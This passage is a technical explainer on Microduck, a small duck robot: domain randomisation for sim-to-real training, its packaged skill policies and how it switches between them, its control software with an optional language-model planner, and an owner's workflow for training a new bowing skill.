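In practice, $p(\xi)$ is usually just a range for each parameter, with every value in the range equally likely.

An early and influential example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), in which Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push an object to a target while varying the simulator's dynamics. The policies performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any real-world training, and they tolerated significant calibration errors.

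The method maximises an average, so the walk it learns depends on how common each condition is. Suppose one way of walking earns a return of 99 on a full battery but only 22 on a weak one, because the duck falls. A more careful walk earns 90 on both. If every simulated duck has a full battery, training will favour the first walk. If half of them have weak batteries, the first walk averages about 60, so training will favour the careful one. But if only 5% have weak batteries, the first walk averages 95, and training will favour it even though one real duck in 20 would fall over.

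Microduck's observation doesn't include the voltage or the floor's friction, so one policy has to work for all the values. The policy does get some hints: for example, a joint that stays far behind its last target suggests a weak motor. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), robots also learn to make movements that reveal their own physical properties, which Microduck's policies can't do.

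### What varies in Microduck's training

*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a set of training tools for humanoids, treats it as established practice to vary a robot's dynamics, mass, ground contact and motor delays, and to add pushes and sensor noise. Microduck's training includes all of these. HannesVonEssen gives the most detailed list. His running policy kept most of its settings from the walking recipe, but the ranges for pushes and centres of mass come from the later stages of his own training.

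| What varies | Range | Why real ducks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 6.5 to 8.2 V | State of charge |
| Command delay | 3 to 6 physics steps | Communication and processing |
| Foot friction | 0.7 to 1.3 | Different floors |
| Friction in the servos | ±10% | Manufacturing and wear |
| Inertia of the motors' rotors | ±10% | Errors in the motor model |
| Mass and inertia of the trunk | ±5% | Manufacturing, added parts |
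| Centre of mass, trunk | up to ±8 mm | Position of battery and cables |
| Centre of mass, head | up to ±6 mm | The same |
| Joint-angle readings | ±0.015 radians (0.9 degrees) | Calibration |
| Tilt of the motion sensor | up to 6 degrees | Mounting |
| Pushes | up to ±0.10 m/s | Bumps from people and furniture |

The servo model underneath is BAM's M6, the most complete of the six friction formulas.

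### Battery voltage and sag

As Microduck's battery runs down, its voltage falls and every servo gets weaker. Each servo controls its motor by rapidly switching the battery voltage on and off, and the position error determines the fraction of time the voltage is on. The same error therefore gives a stationary joint 21% less torque at 6.5 volts than at 8.2 volts. With the motor constants and gain used earlier, and ignoring friction, a joint holding a load of 0.15 N·m would sag 14 degrees below its target at 8.2 volts and almost 18 degrees at 6.5 volts.

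BAM's *mjlab (MuJoCo GPU)* explains that each simulated duck gets a random voltage at the start of training and keeps it after every fall. With 4,096 ducks and HannesVonEssen's range, each 0.1-volt interval contains about 240 ducks. A policy that always adds the same correction for sag will be wrong on most of the ducks. Training therefore favours policies that use the measured joint angles to correct the legs as they move.

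The current that the motors draw pulls the voltage down further. BAM calculates this drop from the resistance of the battery and cables, $R_{\text{drop}}$:

$$V_{\text{eff}} = V_{\text{in}} - R_{\text{drop}}\,I, \qquad I = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{k_t}\sum_i d_i\,\tau_i\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the torque of servo $i$ and $d_i$ is the fraction of time its voltage is on, with a sign for the direction. Suppose the ten leg servos each deliver 0.3 N·m with the voltage on half the time. Each motor carries 0.82 amps but takes an average of only 0.41 amps from the battery, so the total is 4.1 amps. BAM's example settings vary the resistance between 0.05 and 0.15 ohms, which gives a drop of 0.2 to 0.6 volts. (A braking joint sends current back. This can cancel what other joints draw, but the model doesn't let it raise the voltage above $V_{\text{in}}$.)

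Simulating voltage sag discourages the policy from using movements that need all the joints to push hard at once. Such a movement might prevent a fall on a full battery, but on a weak one the voltage would drop just as the joints pushed.

The calculation only works if the developer puts all the servos into one group. If each leg has its own group, BAM doesn't add the two legs' currents together, and the simulated battery is stronger than the real one.

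### Late commands

A real servo responds to the policy with a delay, because the robot's computer has to read the sensors, run the network and send the targets to the servos, which then need time to react. *Noise is all you need* (2026), by Menlo, a company that develops a two-legged robot, attributes many real-world failures to late messages and missed deadlines rather than small errors in friction.

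The simulator imitates this delay by holding back each command for three to six physics steps. At mjlab's default of 200 steps per second, that is 15 to 30 milliseconds, or up to one and a half times the interval between policy decisions. If the duck is tipping, it continues to fall during the delay. In the earlier stick model of a falling robot, a small tilt grows by 15% to 31% before the correction begins.

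A policy trained without a delay can learn to make strong, rapid corrections. On the real robot, it would command one correction and then, because the tilt hadn't changed yet, command another. Both would then take effect and tip the duck the other way, and after a few rounds the duck would be shaking. Such a policy scores badly in a simulation with delays, so training there favours gentler corrections that start earlier. The observation helps a little because it includes the previous action, which may not have reached the motors yet.

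Sensor readings can also be late. HannesVonEssen delays the motion sensor's readings by up to one step and the joint speed readings by a full policy decision (20 milliseconds).

### Friction

Floors differ a lot in how much they grip. When Microduck stands still, each foot presses down with about 3.9 newtons. If the range of 0.7 to 1.3 refers to the friction coefficient, a foot starts to slip at a sideways force of 2.7 newtons on the most slippery simulated floor and 5.1 newtons on the one with the most grip. Training on both encourages the policy to push down more than sideways, because pushing off hard will make it slip on the slippery floor, and to lift its feet, because dragging them will make it trip on the floor with more grip.

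A dusty tile floor may well have a friction coefficient below 0.7, which is outside the range the duck practised on. HannesVonEssen tested the effect of higher friction in simulation. He first gave 512 running ducks random pushes, shifted their centres of mass and tilted their starting positions slightly, and six fell within ten seconds. When he repeated the test with friction between 0.7 and 1.8, 17 fell.

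Training varies the friction inside the servos by only 10%. This makes sense if BAM's measurements of the servo are accurate, but a servo that has become much stiffer with age could fall outside that range.

### Sensor errors and pushes

If the motion sensor is tilted by 6 degrees, the duck is leaning by 6 degrees when its readings show it as upright. Its centre of mass, about 12 cm above the floor, is then more than a centimetre off. Training with this error teaches the policy not to rely on balancing at one exact angle. The training program also adds random noise to the readings so that the policy doesn't react strongly to tiny changes.

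A push in the simulator is a sudden change in the duck's speed. In the stick model, a push of 0.10 m/s means the duck has to shift its support by about 11 mm to avoid falling, which may take a quick step.

Training usually adds these difficulties gradually. HannesVonEssen first trained the duck to run without pushes, then added pushes of 0.03, 0.06 and finally 0.10 m/s. Seeed Studio's *Create a Custom Microduck Motion* adds pushes and varied friction only in the last of three stages. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Walking Including Stairs*, an individual developer's project with the four-legged Unitree Go2, reports that PPO training broke down when all the variations began at once. The developer wrote a program that made the simulation harder only after the policy had passed five checks in a row. The critic, which the real robot never uses, also received the true friction, masses and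 push forces, so its estimates could separate the effect of a bad action from that of a slippery floor.

### Play in the gears

Pollen's training code also includes a version of the duck with backlash, the play between gear teeth. This version adds a hinge in series with each of the 14 servos. The hinge has no motor and can turn freely by one degree either way before it hits a stop. The simulated position sensor is on the output side of the hinge, so its reading includes the play.

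The policy therefore receives the leg's actual position, but it can't move the leg while the hinge is between its stops. This happens whenever the load on a joint changes direction, for example when a foot lands. If the motor turns at 1 radian per second relative to the leg, it takes 35 milliseconds to cross the full two degrees, almost twice the time between policy decisions.

For a small play $\delta$ in radians, a joint at height $h$ above the sole can move the foot forwards or backwards by about $h\delta$. Three joints in each leg swing it in this direction, so the largest shift is

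$$\Delta x = \delta\,(h_{\text{hip}} + h_{\text{knee}} + h_{\text{ankle}})$$

Pollen's launch material doesn't give the leg's dimensions, so this estimate assumes that the hip is 12 cm above the sole, the knee 7 cm and the ankle 2.5 cm. These heights are plausible for a 25 cm robot that, according to RemiFabre's *microduck flamingo cycle*, can lift one foot by about 9 cm in simulation. They add up to 21.5 cm, so if all three joints are off by one degree (0.0175 radians), the foot can shift forward or backward by 0.0175 × 21.5 cm, or 3.8 mm, and the sole can tilt by 3 degrees. The same error in the hip joint that moves the leg sideways can also shift the foot sideways by up to 2.1 mm.

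These worst cases assume that all the gaps open the same way. If the position of each hinge were random, the typical forward or backward error would be about 1.4 mm. This is much less than the 11 mm step after a push, but the error can change direction with every step.

Tests on BRUCE, another small humanoid, suggest that backlash matters. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies for BRUCE were brittle on the real robot if the simulation left out backlash. When the simulation included backlash and joint flexibility, the robot lifted its feet and stepped earlier after a disturbance. This comparison was based on how the robot moved, not on a count of falls. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes a different approach, which puts motion sensors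 on a miniature humanoid's feet. Microduck has motion sensors only in its body and head.

HannesVonEssen used the backlash version only to test his running policy, not to train it. With backlash, three of 256 ducks fell, compared with four of 512 without it, and the ducks ran about 1% slower. The policy seems to cope well with this amount of backlash, at least in simulation. But real gears also bend under load, which he lists among the remaining risks.

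### What robustness costs

In the battery example, the careful walk gave up 9 points on a full battery to avoid falls on a weak one. A policy that has to work for a very wide range of robots may give up much more. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy may choose actions that are safe across the whole range and move cautiously even on a robot that matches the design exactly.

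A sturdier gait can also use more energy. In *microduck rough walk g*, RemiFabre reports that his policy for rough ground needs 17% more motor power on a flat floor than the official walk, which would also heat the servos more. However, *microduck rough walk e* describes a related policy that needs no extra power but recovers slightly less well from pushes. Both results come from simulation and concern rough terrain more than varied motors. Randomisation doesn't always make a robot slower either, since the bicycle robot's policy without it was slightly slower in simulation than the others.

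Narrow ranges are risky too, because a policy can get worse just outside the conditions it practised in. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation with TOCABI, a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid. A policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.1% of 20-second walks under conditions drawn from the training ranges. When the researchers widened the ranges by 10% and also changed the floor's friction, the policy succeeded in 89.5%.

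Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) trains a policy with randomisation but guides it towards the gait that would be desirable in an ideal simulator. The resulting policy followed speed commands more accurately in simulation and on a real robot.

### Effects that nobody modelled

Wider ranges don't help if the simulator leaves an effect out altogether. Varying mass or floor friction, for example, can't reproduce static friction in the joints, which holds a joint still until the motor pulls hard enough. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that domain randomisation usually omits static friction. In their experiments, policies trained without it performed much worse on the real robot.

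Cha and colleagues tested this limit by adding a spring to each of TOCABI's simulated joints after training and commanding the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. It collapsed under two of the three policies trained with randomisation and made no progress under the third. Even without the springs, it averaged only 0.42 m/s with these policies, so they may not have been a strong example of the method. On a laboratory floor, however, the real robot followed commands about as well with these policies as with the alternatives. It fell when tested with them on a gym mat 6 cm thick.

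The researchers' own method adds extra torques directly to the joints. In every episode, a small neural network with random weights computes these torques from the robot's current state. They can imitate effects that the simulator has no setting for, such as springy joints. All the policies trained this way crossed the mat, and they still averaged 0.36 m/s in the spring test. However, the researchers had to leave half of the simulated robots undisturbed for the policy to learn a proper gait.

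Microduck's simulation already includes static friction, through BAM. The simulation probably doesn't include soft carpet, warm motors or bending gears, and Microduck will have to deal with all three in an ordinary home.

### Measuring more and varying less

A developer who measures the robot more accurately can use narrower ranges. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hang a robot up so that its legs swing freely, move all the joints at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the angles. They then replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters and search for the copy that moves most like the real robot. Each joint has four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and an error in the angle reading), and all the joints share one delay.

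Bjelonic and colleagues then trained policies without varying these parameters, and the policies worked on three main robots and ten others. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, used 32% less energy for a given weight and distance than with earlier methods. Part of this saving probably comes from a new reward for saving energy, so the figure doesn't measure how much randomisation reduces efficiency. The training still included sensor noise, pushes, and variation in the terrain and the floor's friction, which can't be predicted by measuring the motors.

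An owner could try the same procedure on one Microduck. The robot has 14 joints, so the search would have 57 parameters, slightly more than the roughly 49 that Bjelonic and colleagues typically use. But Microduck's servos have cheap gears with more friction and backlash than ANYmal's, and the method doesn't model backlash.

Pollen's problem is different because the same policy has to work on thousands of ducks. Measuring one duck accurately doesn't remove the differences between ducks, or between a full battery and an empty one. Menlo's *Domain Randomization* gives a sensible rule: "Randomize what is known to vary." Its ranges are similar to Microduck's, with ±10% for the strength of the motors' response and ±0.02 radians for the joint-angle readings. Pollen would have to measure many new and worn servos to choose such ranges well. No published data seem to show how much Microduck's servos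 differ, so it's hard to judge whether 10% is enough.

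## The ready-made skills and how the robot switches between them

Walking is only one of Microduck's skills. When the robot sits down or kicks a ball, a different neural network controls the same 14 joints, and a program on the robot selects which network runs.

### Seven moves and nine files

In its press kit, Pollen Robotics advertises seven trained moves "in the box". Gear Live's *Hugging Face’s $399 Microduck Ships With Its Training Code on GitHub* (2026) names seven: walking, sitting, crouching, kicking, grabbing, roller-skating and getting back up. The developer notes on Hugging Face list nine policy files. The two lists fit together like this:

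| Advertised move | Policy files |
|---|---|
| Walk | Walking |
| Sit | Sitting and standing up |
| Crouch | Standing with an adjustable body pose (probably) |
| Kick | Left kick, right kick |
| Grab | Ground pick |
| Roller-skate | Skating, crouching on skates |
| Get back up | None of its own |
| Not among the seven | Forward roll |

The entry for crouching is a guess. The only file with "crouch" in its name is for skates, but the standing policy takes body-pose commands, so it can presumably lower the body.

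The count differs again in Pollen's training code, which is organised by task. Seeed Studio lists eight families of tasks. One covers kicks with either foot, and two teach the duck to get up, either as a separate skill or combined with walking. The list has no task for standing still or for crouching on skates, so either there are more than eight families or some policies came from variants of these.

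Seeed Studio also runs seven of the nine policies together in a simulator, but this set differs from the seven advertised moves. It includes both kicks and the forward roll, and leaves out the two skating policies.

"In the box" is also a slight overstatement. According to Pollen's product page, the robot comes with a battery, a cable and a game controller. The skates are in a $39 accessory pack with a ball and a laser pointer.

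### What each skill has to do

Pollen describes most of these movements in a single line, so some of the start and end states below are inferred from its video captions and file names.

| Skill | Starts from | Command | Finished when | What the policy can't sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Lying on the floor | Velocity, if combined with walking | Upright | Furniture in the way |
| Sitting and standing up | Either posture | A flag for the posture | Holding that posture | Contact with the floor |
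| Ground pick | Standing | Progress through the movement | Upright again | The object |
| Kick | Standing | Left or right, by choice of file | Back on both feet | The ball |
| Forward roll | Standing | A trigger | Back on its feet | The space ahead |
| Skating | Standing on skates | Velocity | It runs until stopped | Whether the skates are on |

**Getting up.** Walking practice ends the episode when the duck falls, but here the episode must continue so that the duck can practise getting up. Suppose the duck earns one point for every upright step and nothing while it lies down, with $\gamma$ at 0.99. Its return, counted from the moment it falls, is about 60 if it gets up in one second, 37 if it takes two seconds, and 0 if it stays down. A quick recovery therefore scores higher even without a bonus for speed. The real reward probably also includes points for partial progress, because an untrained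 duck would almost never get to its feet by accident.

Pollen's clip starts with the duck flat on its back. Gear Live writes that it gets up after "most falls", a stronger claim than Pollen's "many common falls".

The **sitting** policy makes the duck both sit down and stand up. A flag in the command selects the posture, and the policy moves the duck into that posture and holds it there. The policy receives no touch readings, so it can detect the floor under the body only indirectly, for instance when a joint stops short of its target.

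**Ground pick.** The duck lowers its beak to the floor, scoops and comes back up. The command for this skill is a *phase*, which measures how far the movement has progressed. If the whole movement took two seconds, a phase running from 0 to 1 would increase by 0.01 at every policy decision. The beak would be on its way down at 0.3 and on its way up at 0.7, but the joint angles could be nearly the same at both moments. Joint speeds help to distinguish the descent from the ascent while the duck is moving, but not when it pauses at the bottom.

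The phase advances whether or not there is an object under the beak. If the beak picks something up, the policy receives no measurement of the extra weight, so it can respond only once the body starts to tip or the joints sag. An object of 100 grams, roughly the most Microduck can lift, adds an eighth to the robot's mass. If it hangs 8 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass, it moves the combined centre of mass forwards by about 9 mm.

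The 61 numbers the kicking policy receives don't include the ball's position. The simulator has that position, so a reward can still depend on where the ball goes. The policy can then learn a swing that works where the ball usually lies during training, but it can't adjust that swing to a ball somewhere else.

If the duck stops 22 cm from a ball but faces 5 degrees away from it, the ball is about 2 cm to one side of where it should be. That may be enough for a small foot to hit it badly or miss. The person or program steering the duck has to line it up accurately before the kick begins.

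Some soccer robots give the kicking policy the ball's position. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that receives estimates of where the ball and the goal are. To imitate a real vision system, the training adds errors that depend on speed, delays the estimates and sometimes omits them, as if something blocked the view. With these estimates the policy can aim the kick itself, but the robot needs a working vision system throughout the movement, whereas Microduck can kick with its camera covered.

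**The forward roll.** The direction of gravity indicates how far the duck has rolled. In the convention used earlier, the reading is (0, 0, −1) when the duck is upright, (1, 0, 0) when it is face down, (0, 0, 1) when it is upside down and (−1, 0, 0) when it is on its back. The reading is the same before and after a complete roll, so it can't show whether the duck has already rolled. Something else, such as a timer, has to prevent a second roll.

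**Skating.** The skating policy takes velocity commands, like the walking policy. The observation doesn't include whether the skates are on, so the robot needs a separate skating mode. In this mode, the crouching policy replaces the ground pick, so the control that normally makes the duck dip its beak makes it crouch instead.

### How one policy takes over from another

Every policy takes 61 numbers and returns 14, so the software can change skills simply by sending the next observation to a different network. It fills in the 13 command numbers as that network requires and sets unused ones to zero. Each ONNX file includes its own input scaling, so the software can give every network the same raw sensor readings. The change can take effect at the next decision, a fiftieth of a second later.

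The robot's body can't change so abruptly. A policy may do badly if it takes over in a position it never met in training. The kick policy, for example, has probably never started from a fast walk. XenderYang's *MicroDuck Cloud Policies (official ONNX used in duck_play demos)*, a set of files for simulated ball games, therefore uses the standing policy to let the duck settle before a kick. After the kick, the duck goes "straight back to walking", according to Pollen's product page.

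The joint targets can also jump at a handover. For example, if a kick ends with a target of 0.4 radians for one hip and the standing policy's first target is 0, the jump adds only about 1.7 volts to the motor's command at the servo gain discussed earlier. This is far less than the battery can supply, so the joint swings back fairly gently.

An episodic policy can make the next handover easier by ending in a pose from which another policy can take over. For instance, neil-jo's *polite-bow* runs for 4.0 seconds (200 decisions) and returns the duck to a standing pose.

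A policy cannot signal that it has finished or failed, because all 14 of its outputs are joint targets. If someone knocks the duck over halfway through a bow, a timer still runs to the end. RemiFabre warns of a similar problem with a policy that balances on one leg for as long as a flag is set to 1. If a push makes the simulated duck put its foot down, it lifts the foot again and keeps doing so until something outside the policy changes the flag.

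Outside software may also have to correct a policy's outputs. llama's *microduck beak throw* describes a policy that throws a small simulated ball about half a metre; the standing policy then takes over. The policy succeeded in all 50 simulated trials, but in each one the raw network produced joint targets beyond a strict limit, so the program that runs it has to cut them back to safe values.

### Walking, falling and walking again

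In current versions of the robot's software, a single policy can walk, get up after a fall, and walk again, so the robot doesn't need to switch to a separate policy for getting up and then back.

The evidence comes from Rok (2026), in *quackd*, an independent open-source program for controlling robots with language models. According to its documentation, a Microduck with a current software release walks using a file called velstand.onnx, and Pollen says that its newest walking policy also gets the duck up after a fall. The name matches the training task that combines walking and recovery. Here is what happens if a cat knocks over a duck that is running this policy:

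1. The owner pushes the stick forwards, and the command becomes, say, 0.3 m/s ahead. Gravity reads about (0, 0, −1), and the duck walks.
2. The cat knocks the duck onto its back. Gravity now reads about (−1, 0, 0). The owner is still pushing the stick, so the command hasn't changed.
3. The same network receives the new readings. In training, it earned more reward by getting up from positions like this, so it now returns joint targets that raise the body.
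4. Gravity returns to about (0, 0, −1). Because the command is still 0.3 m/s, the duck walks on.

Changes in the sensor readings trigger each change of behaviour, so no other program has to detect the fall. If the owner lets go of the stick while the duck is down, the duck gets up and stands still.

With two separate policies, a program would have to decide when to switch. It could treat any tilt beyond 60 degrees as a fall, run the get-up policy until the duck had been upright for half a second, and then return to walking. If the tilt limit is too low, the program interrupts stumbles that the walking policy could have corrected, and if it is too high, a duck leaning against a wall may never count as fallen. A combined policy doesn't need this limit, but one network has to learn two quite different movements.

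It is less clear how the earlier set of nine files handled falls. The notes on Hugging Face list the walking file's role as "walking / velstand", which suggests it could do both. But its original file name refers only to walking on rough ground, and the set has no separate file for getting up.

The combined policy helps only while it is active, so if the duck falls during a kick, it has to wait until the walking policy takes over again to get up. Seeed Studio's list includes no task for getting up on skates, so a skating duck that falls may need someone to stand it up.

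Pirrone's *new_velstand_test* comes from a version of the training code called "protective_fall", so he may also be teaching the duck to land in a way that does less damage.

### The program that runs the policies

The control program on the robot, robotd, runs the whole 50 Hz loop, from reading the sensors to commanding the servos. Other programs, mediad, padd and tofd, run alongside it and, judging by their names, handle the camera and sound, the gamepad, and the depth sensor respectively. Because these programs are separate, the duck should be able to keep its balance even if the camera program crashes.

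Other software requests movements from robotd by sending it short messages. When walking commands stop arriving, robotd sets the velocity to zero, so quackd repeats the command every 100 milliseconds. If the steering program freezes, the duck stops walking and the policy continues to balance it.

A configuration file assigns a policy file to each role, such as "walk" or "stand". An owner can try a new walk by changing one line and restarting robotd. When robotd loads a policy file, it checks the number of inputs and outputs. The older 51-input policies fail this check, and the error message gives the actual and expected numbers. According to the notes on Hugging Face, the check has already caught a wrong file that would otherwise have made the robot move "in ways nobody could explain".

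The check detects only a wrong number of inputs or outputs, so it would pass a kick policy in the walking slot. It would also pass a walking policy whose developer forgot to include the input scaling, even though that policy would misread every sensor.

If a policy fails to load, robotd reports the reason and keeps the robot in its current pose, so a robot that is already standing doesn't collapse. But holding the joints at fixed angles doesn't actively balance the robot, so a push could still knock it over.

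### Steering with a gamepad or a camera

The owner uses a gamepad to aim the robot and decide what it does. In Seeed Studio's simulator demo, a keyboard replaces the gamepad. The arrow keys set the velocity, G starts the ground pick, Y makes the duck sit or stand up, R starts a roll, and K and L make it kick with the left and right foot. No key selects the standing policy, so the demo presumably switches to it when the velocity command is zero.

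Axios lists following a laser pointer among Microduck's preset behaviours. In its launch post, Pollen Robotics says that owners can also let the duck "react to its surroundings". Pollen's launch material doesn't explain how the laser follower works, but quackd uses a simple method for following a coloured ball. It looks for pixels of the right colour and calculates the ball's direction and distance:

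$$\text{bearing} = \arctan\frac{x}{f}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{f D}{w}$$

Here $x$ is how far the ball is from the centre of the image, $w$ is its width in the image, and $f$ is the camera's focal length, all in pixels. $D$ is the ball's real diameter.

If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, $f$ is about 554 pixels. A 4 cm ball that appears 38 pixels wide and 180 pixels to the left of the centre is then about 58 cm away and 18 degrees to the left. These numbers depend on the camera settings being correct. If the image really covers 70 degrees, the ball is only 48 cm away, and the duck will reach it 10 cm sooner than expected. A laser dot has no fixed size, so a follower would have to estimate its distance another way, such as from how low it appears in the image, or just keep walking towards it.

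quackd's steering program repeats this calculation ten times a second and sends new velocity commands. It also has to allow for the walking policy's habits. In quackd's physics simulator, Pollen's earlier walking policy doesn't move at all when the commanded speed is too low. A steering program that slows down smoothly as it nears the ball could therefore stop too early.

In XenderYang's demos, the duck uses this kind of control to chase a ball, follow a person and bring a ball to its owner. The demos need only the walking, standing and two kicking policies. The ball-fetching demo doesn't use the ground pick, so the duck presumably moves the ball with its feet.

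### Letting a language model choose

quackd adds a language model above the steering program. The owner types a goal such as "find the ball and kick it", and the model receives a camera image or a text description of it, the robot's state and a list of available skills. It chooses one skill, quackd runs it, and the model then receives the result and chooses again. The model never sets a joint angle on Microduck.

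The slowest part makes the broadest decisions:

| Part | Decisions per second | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.2 to 1 | Which skill to use next |
| Steering program | 10 | How fast to walk and where to turn |
| Policy | 50 | A target angle for each joint |

A language model is far too slow to balance a duck. In one quackd test on a real desktop arm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 3.3 to 8.2 seconds per answer, and the camera images were 5.6 to 12.5 seconds old when the model received them. A duck walking at 0.3 m/s would cover 2.4 metres in eight seconds, so a model this slow couldn't steer it around furniture either.

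Rok describes one run in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The duck searched for the ball by turning in four steps until the camera detected it, 18 degrees to the left and about 58 cm away. The steering program then brought the duck to within 22 cm of the ball, facing it, in 27 rounds of its ten-per-second loop. The duck then performed the right kick, for which the kick policy only had to swing the leg. The ball moved 53 cm, and the duck quacked.

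In this run, a fixed script was used in place of the language model. With the same script, the task succeeded on all ten test set-ups in the simple simulator, and on nine or ten in a physics simulator that ran Pollen's earlier walking policy. The skills and the steering program can therefore work together in simulation, but these tests didn't measure how well a language model chooses. quackd has not yet controlled a real Microduck.

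Rok writes that a slow or confused language model "degrades the task, never the balance". This is mostly right, because the walking policy keeps running no matter what the model chooses. But a bad choice could still send the duck towards the edge of a desk. quackd checks that the duck hasn't fallen before it starts a skill, but a duck standing at the edge would still pass that check.

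## How an owner trains a new skill

Microduck has no ready-made bowing skill, so an owner who wants one has to train it or install someone else's. Bowing is a good first project because the duck moves slowly and keeps both feet on the floor. Seeed Studio's tutorial uses it as an example and outlines the process from the first plan to the finished policy file.

### Planning the bow

The easiest way to start is to copy the file for a similar skill. Pollen's training code has a file for each skill, which sets up the simulation, the command and the rewards. Seeed Studio suggests the sitting file for a skill that switches between two postures and the forward-roll file for anything fast. For a bow, it suggests the ground-pick file, because in that skill the robot goes down, pauses and comes back up.

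The command is a phase that runs from 0 to 1, as in the ground pick. The tutorial divides this phase into four parts. The last two columns apply the division to a bow that takes four seconds, or 200 decisions.

| Phase | Movement | Time | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Descend | 1.0 s | 50 |
| 0.25 to 0.55 | Hold | 1.2 s | 60 |
| 0.55 to 0.85 | Return | 1.2 s | 60 |
| 0.85 to 1 | Stabilise | 0.6 s | 30 |

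Next, the developer chooses the pose the robot will hold. The tutorial's sample pose sets both legs to −0.20 radians at the hip, 0.30 at the knee and −0.10 at the ankle, with the neck at 0.35 and the head at 0.20.

Seeed Studio warns that these numbers are only a starting point, and they need checking. The same tutorial includes a tested pose for a split with both soles level. In that pose, the hip angle minus the knee angle plus the ankle angle is very close to zero for each leg, which apparently keeps the soles parallel to the trunk. For the bow, the same sum is −0.60 radians, so if the soles stay flat, the trunk should lean forwards by about 34 degrees, with the neck and head bent further. That may well tip the duck over. People keep their balance in a deep bow by pushing their hips back, and the developer can look for a similar pose in the simulator before training starts.

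The target also has to move gradually between standing and bowing:

$$q^*(\varphi) = q_{\text{home}} + s(\varphi)\,\big(q_{\text{bow}} - q_{\text{home}}\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the phase, and $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 during the descent, stays at 1 during the hold, and then falls back to 0. A common choice for the descent is $s = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, where $x$ is the fraction of the descent completed. If the neck's home angle is 0, its target is 0.04 radians after ten decisions and 0.175 radians after 25. If the target jumped straight to 0.35 radians, the neck would have to turn at 17.5 radians per second to get there by the next decision, well above the servo's rated top speed.

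The training program uses these target angles only to compute the reward. The policy receives the phase but not the targets, so the robot doesn't need them once the policy is trained.

### A reward that produces the wrong movement

A beginner might write a simple reward for bowing that gives one point for every decision at which the head is low. The first column of points below shows what different ducks would earn with this reward over 200 decisions. The second column uses a better reward, which gives one point for each decision at which the head is low during the hold or the duck is standing upright during the last part. The example assumes that the head counts as low only at the full depth of the bow, and that a fall doesn't end the episode.

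| Behaviour | Head low at any time | Head low in the hold, upright at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 30 |
| Bows and comes back up | 60 | 90 |
| Squats with a straight neck and stands up again | 60 | 90 |
| Bows and stays down | 150 | 60 |
| Falls onto its beak within half a second | 175 | 60 |

With the first reward, the duck scores highest by falling on its face. If falling ended the episode, it would instead bow and stay down. The second reward fixes both problems, but a squat still scores as high as a bow because both lower the head.

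This is why Seeed Studio recommends several rewards at once. One term compares the joints with the target pose for the current phase, which distinguishes the bow from the squat. Others cover head height, the recovery at the end and foot contact with the floor, while penalties discourage abrupt actions, hard impacts and collisions. The developer also has to check the sign of each weight. Some functions in the code already return a negative number for bad behaviour, so giving one of them a negative weight turns the penalty into a bonus, and the duck might learn to shake as hard as it can.

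A robot-simulation tutorial from Pomona College advises developers to look for policies that exploit reward bugs, approximations in the contact physics, or the rules for ending an episode. The duck on its beak is an example of the last kind.

### From a short trial to a finished policy

Before training, the developer runs the new task with random actions and watches one duck. This reveals basic mistakes, such as a joint that turns the wrong way or a duck that starts partly inside the floor.

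The next test uses 64 ducks and five iterations. If each duck makes 24 decisions per iteration, as in the earlier example, that is about two and a half minutes of simulated practice. That is too short for a duck to learn to bow, but a programming error will usually stop the program during this test instead of ruining a long run.

The full run in the tutorial uses 2,048 simulated ducks and 2,000 iterations, or roughly 23 days of practice. Seeed Studio divides training into stages. The duck first discovers the movement under easy conditions, then learns to hold the pose and recover properly, and finally has to cope with pushes and varied friction. The score for the bow itself is a better measure of progress than the total score, which can rise just because the duck is moving more smoothly.

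The developer then watches the result, because a bow that is ugly or not what the developer wanted can still score high. If the movement looks right, the export script turns the policy into an ONNX file, and the developer tests that file in the simulator too before installing it on a robot.

The tutorial only outlines the bow. The new movement Seeed Studio trained is a six-second split, in which the left foot slides forwards and the right foot backwards until they are about 9.5 cm apart. Training used 2,048 simulated ducks and ran for 1,000 iterations. Late in training, the ducks completed 12-second episodes without falling and earned close to the maximum reward for the pose and the distance between the feet.

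The split needed an extra term in its reward because some joints must move far to reach their targets. If the pose bonus is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$ and a hip is $e$ = 1.2 radians from its target, the bonus is 0.3% of its maximum, and moving the hip 0.1 radians closer raises it only to 0.8%. A penalty proportional to $|e|$ shrinks by the same amount for every 0.1 radians the hip moves closer, so the training program can use it to find the right direction even when the hip is far away.

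### Harder movements

Seeed Studio switched to the split after experimenting with balancing on one leg, because the split seemed more feasible. RemiFabre did train the duck to balance on one leg. In simulation, it shifts its weight onto one foot, lifts the other and holds it up for more than ten seconds. It fell in two of 24 random trials, after backward pushes of 0.18 m/s or more.

For some movements, a sensible reward still isn't enough. Suppose a reward gives one point for a completed backflip and nothing otherwise. An untrained duck will almost never do a backflip by accident, so almost every attempt earns zero. PPO learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so it can't learn when all the attempts score the same.

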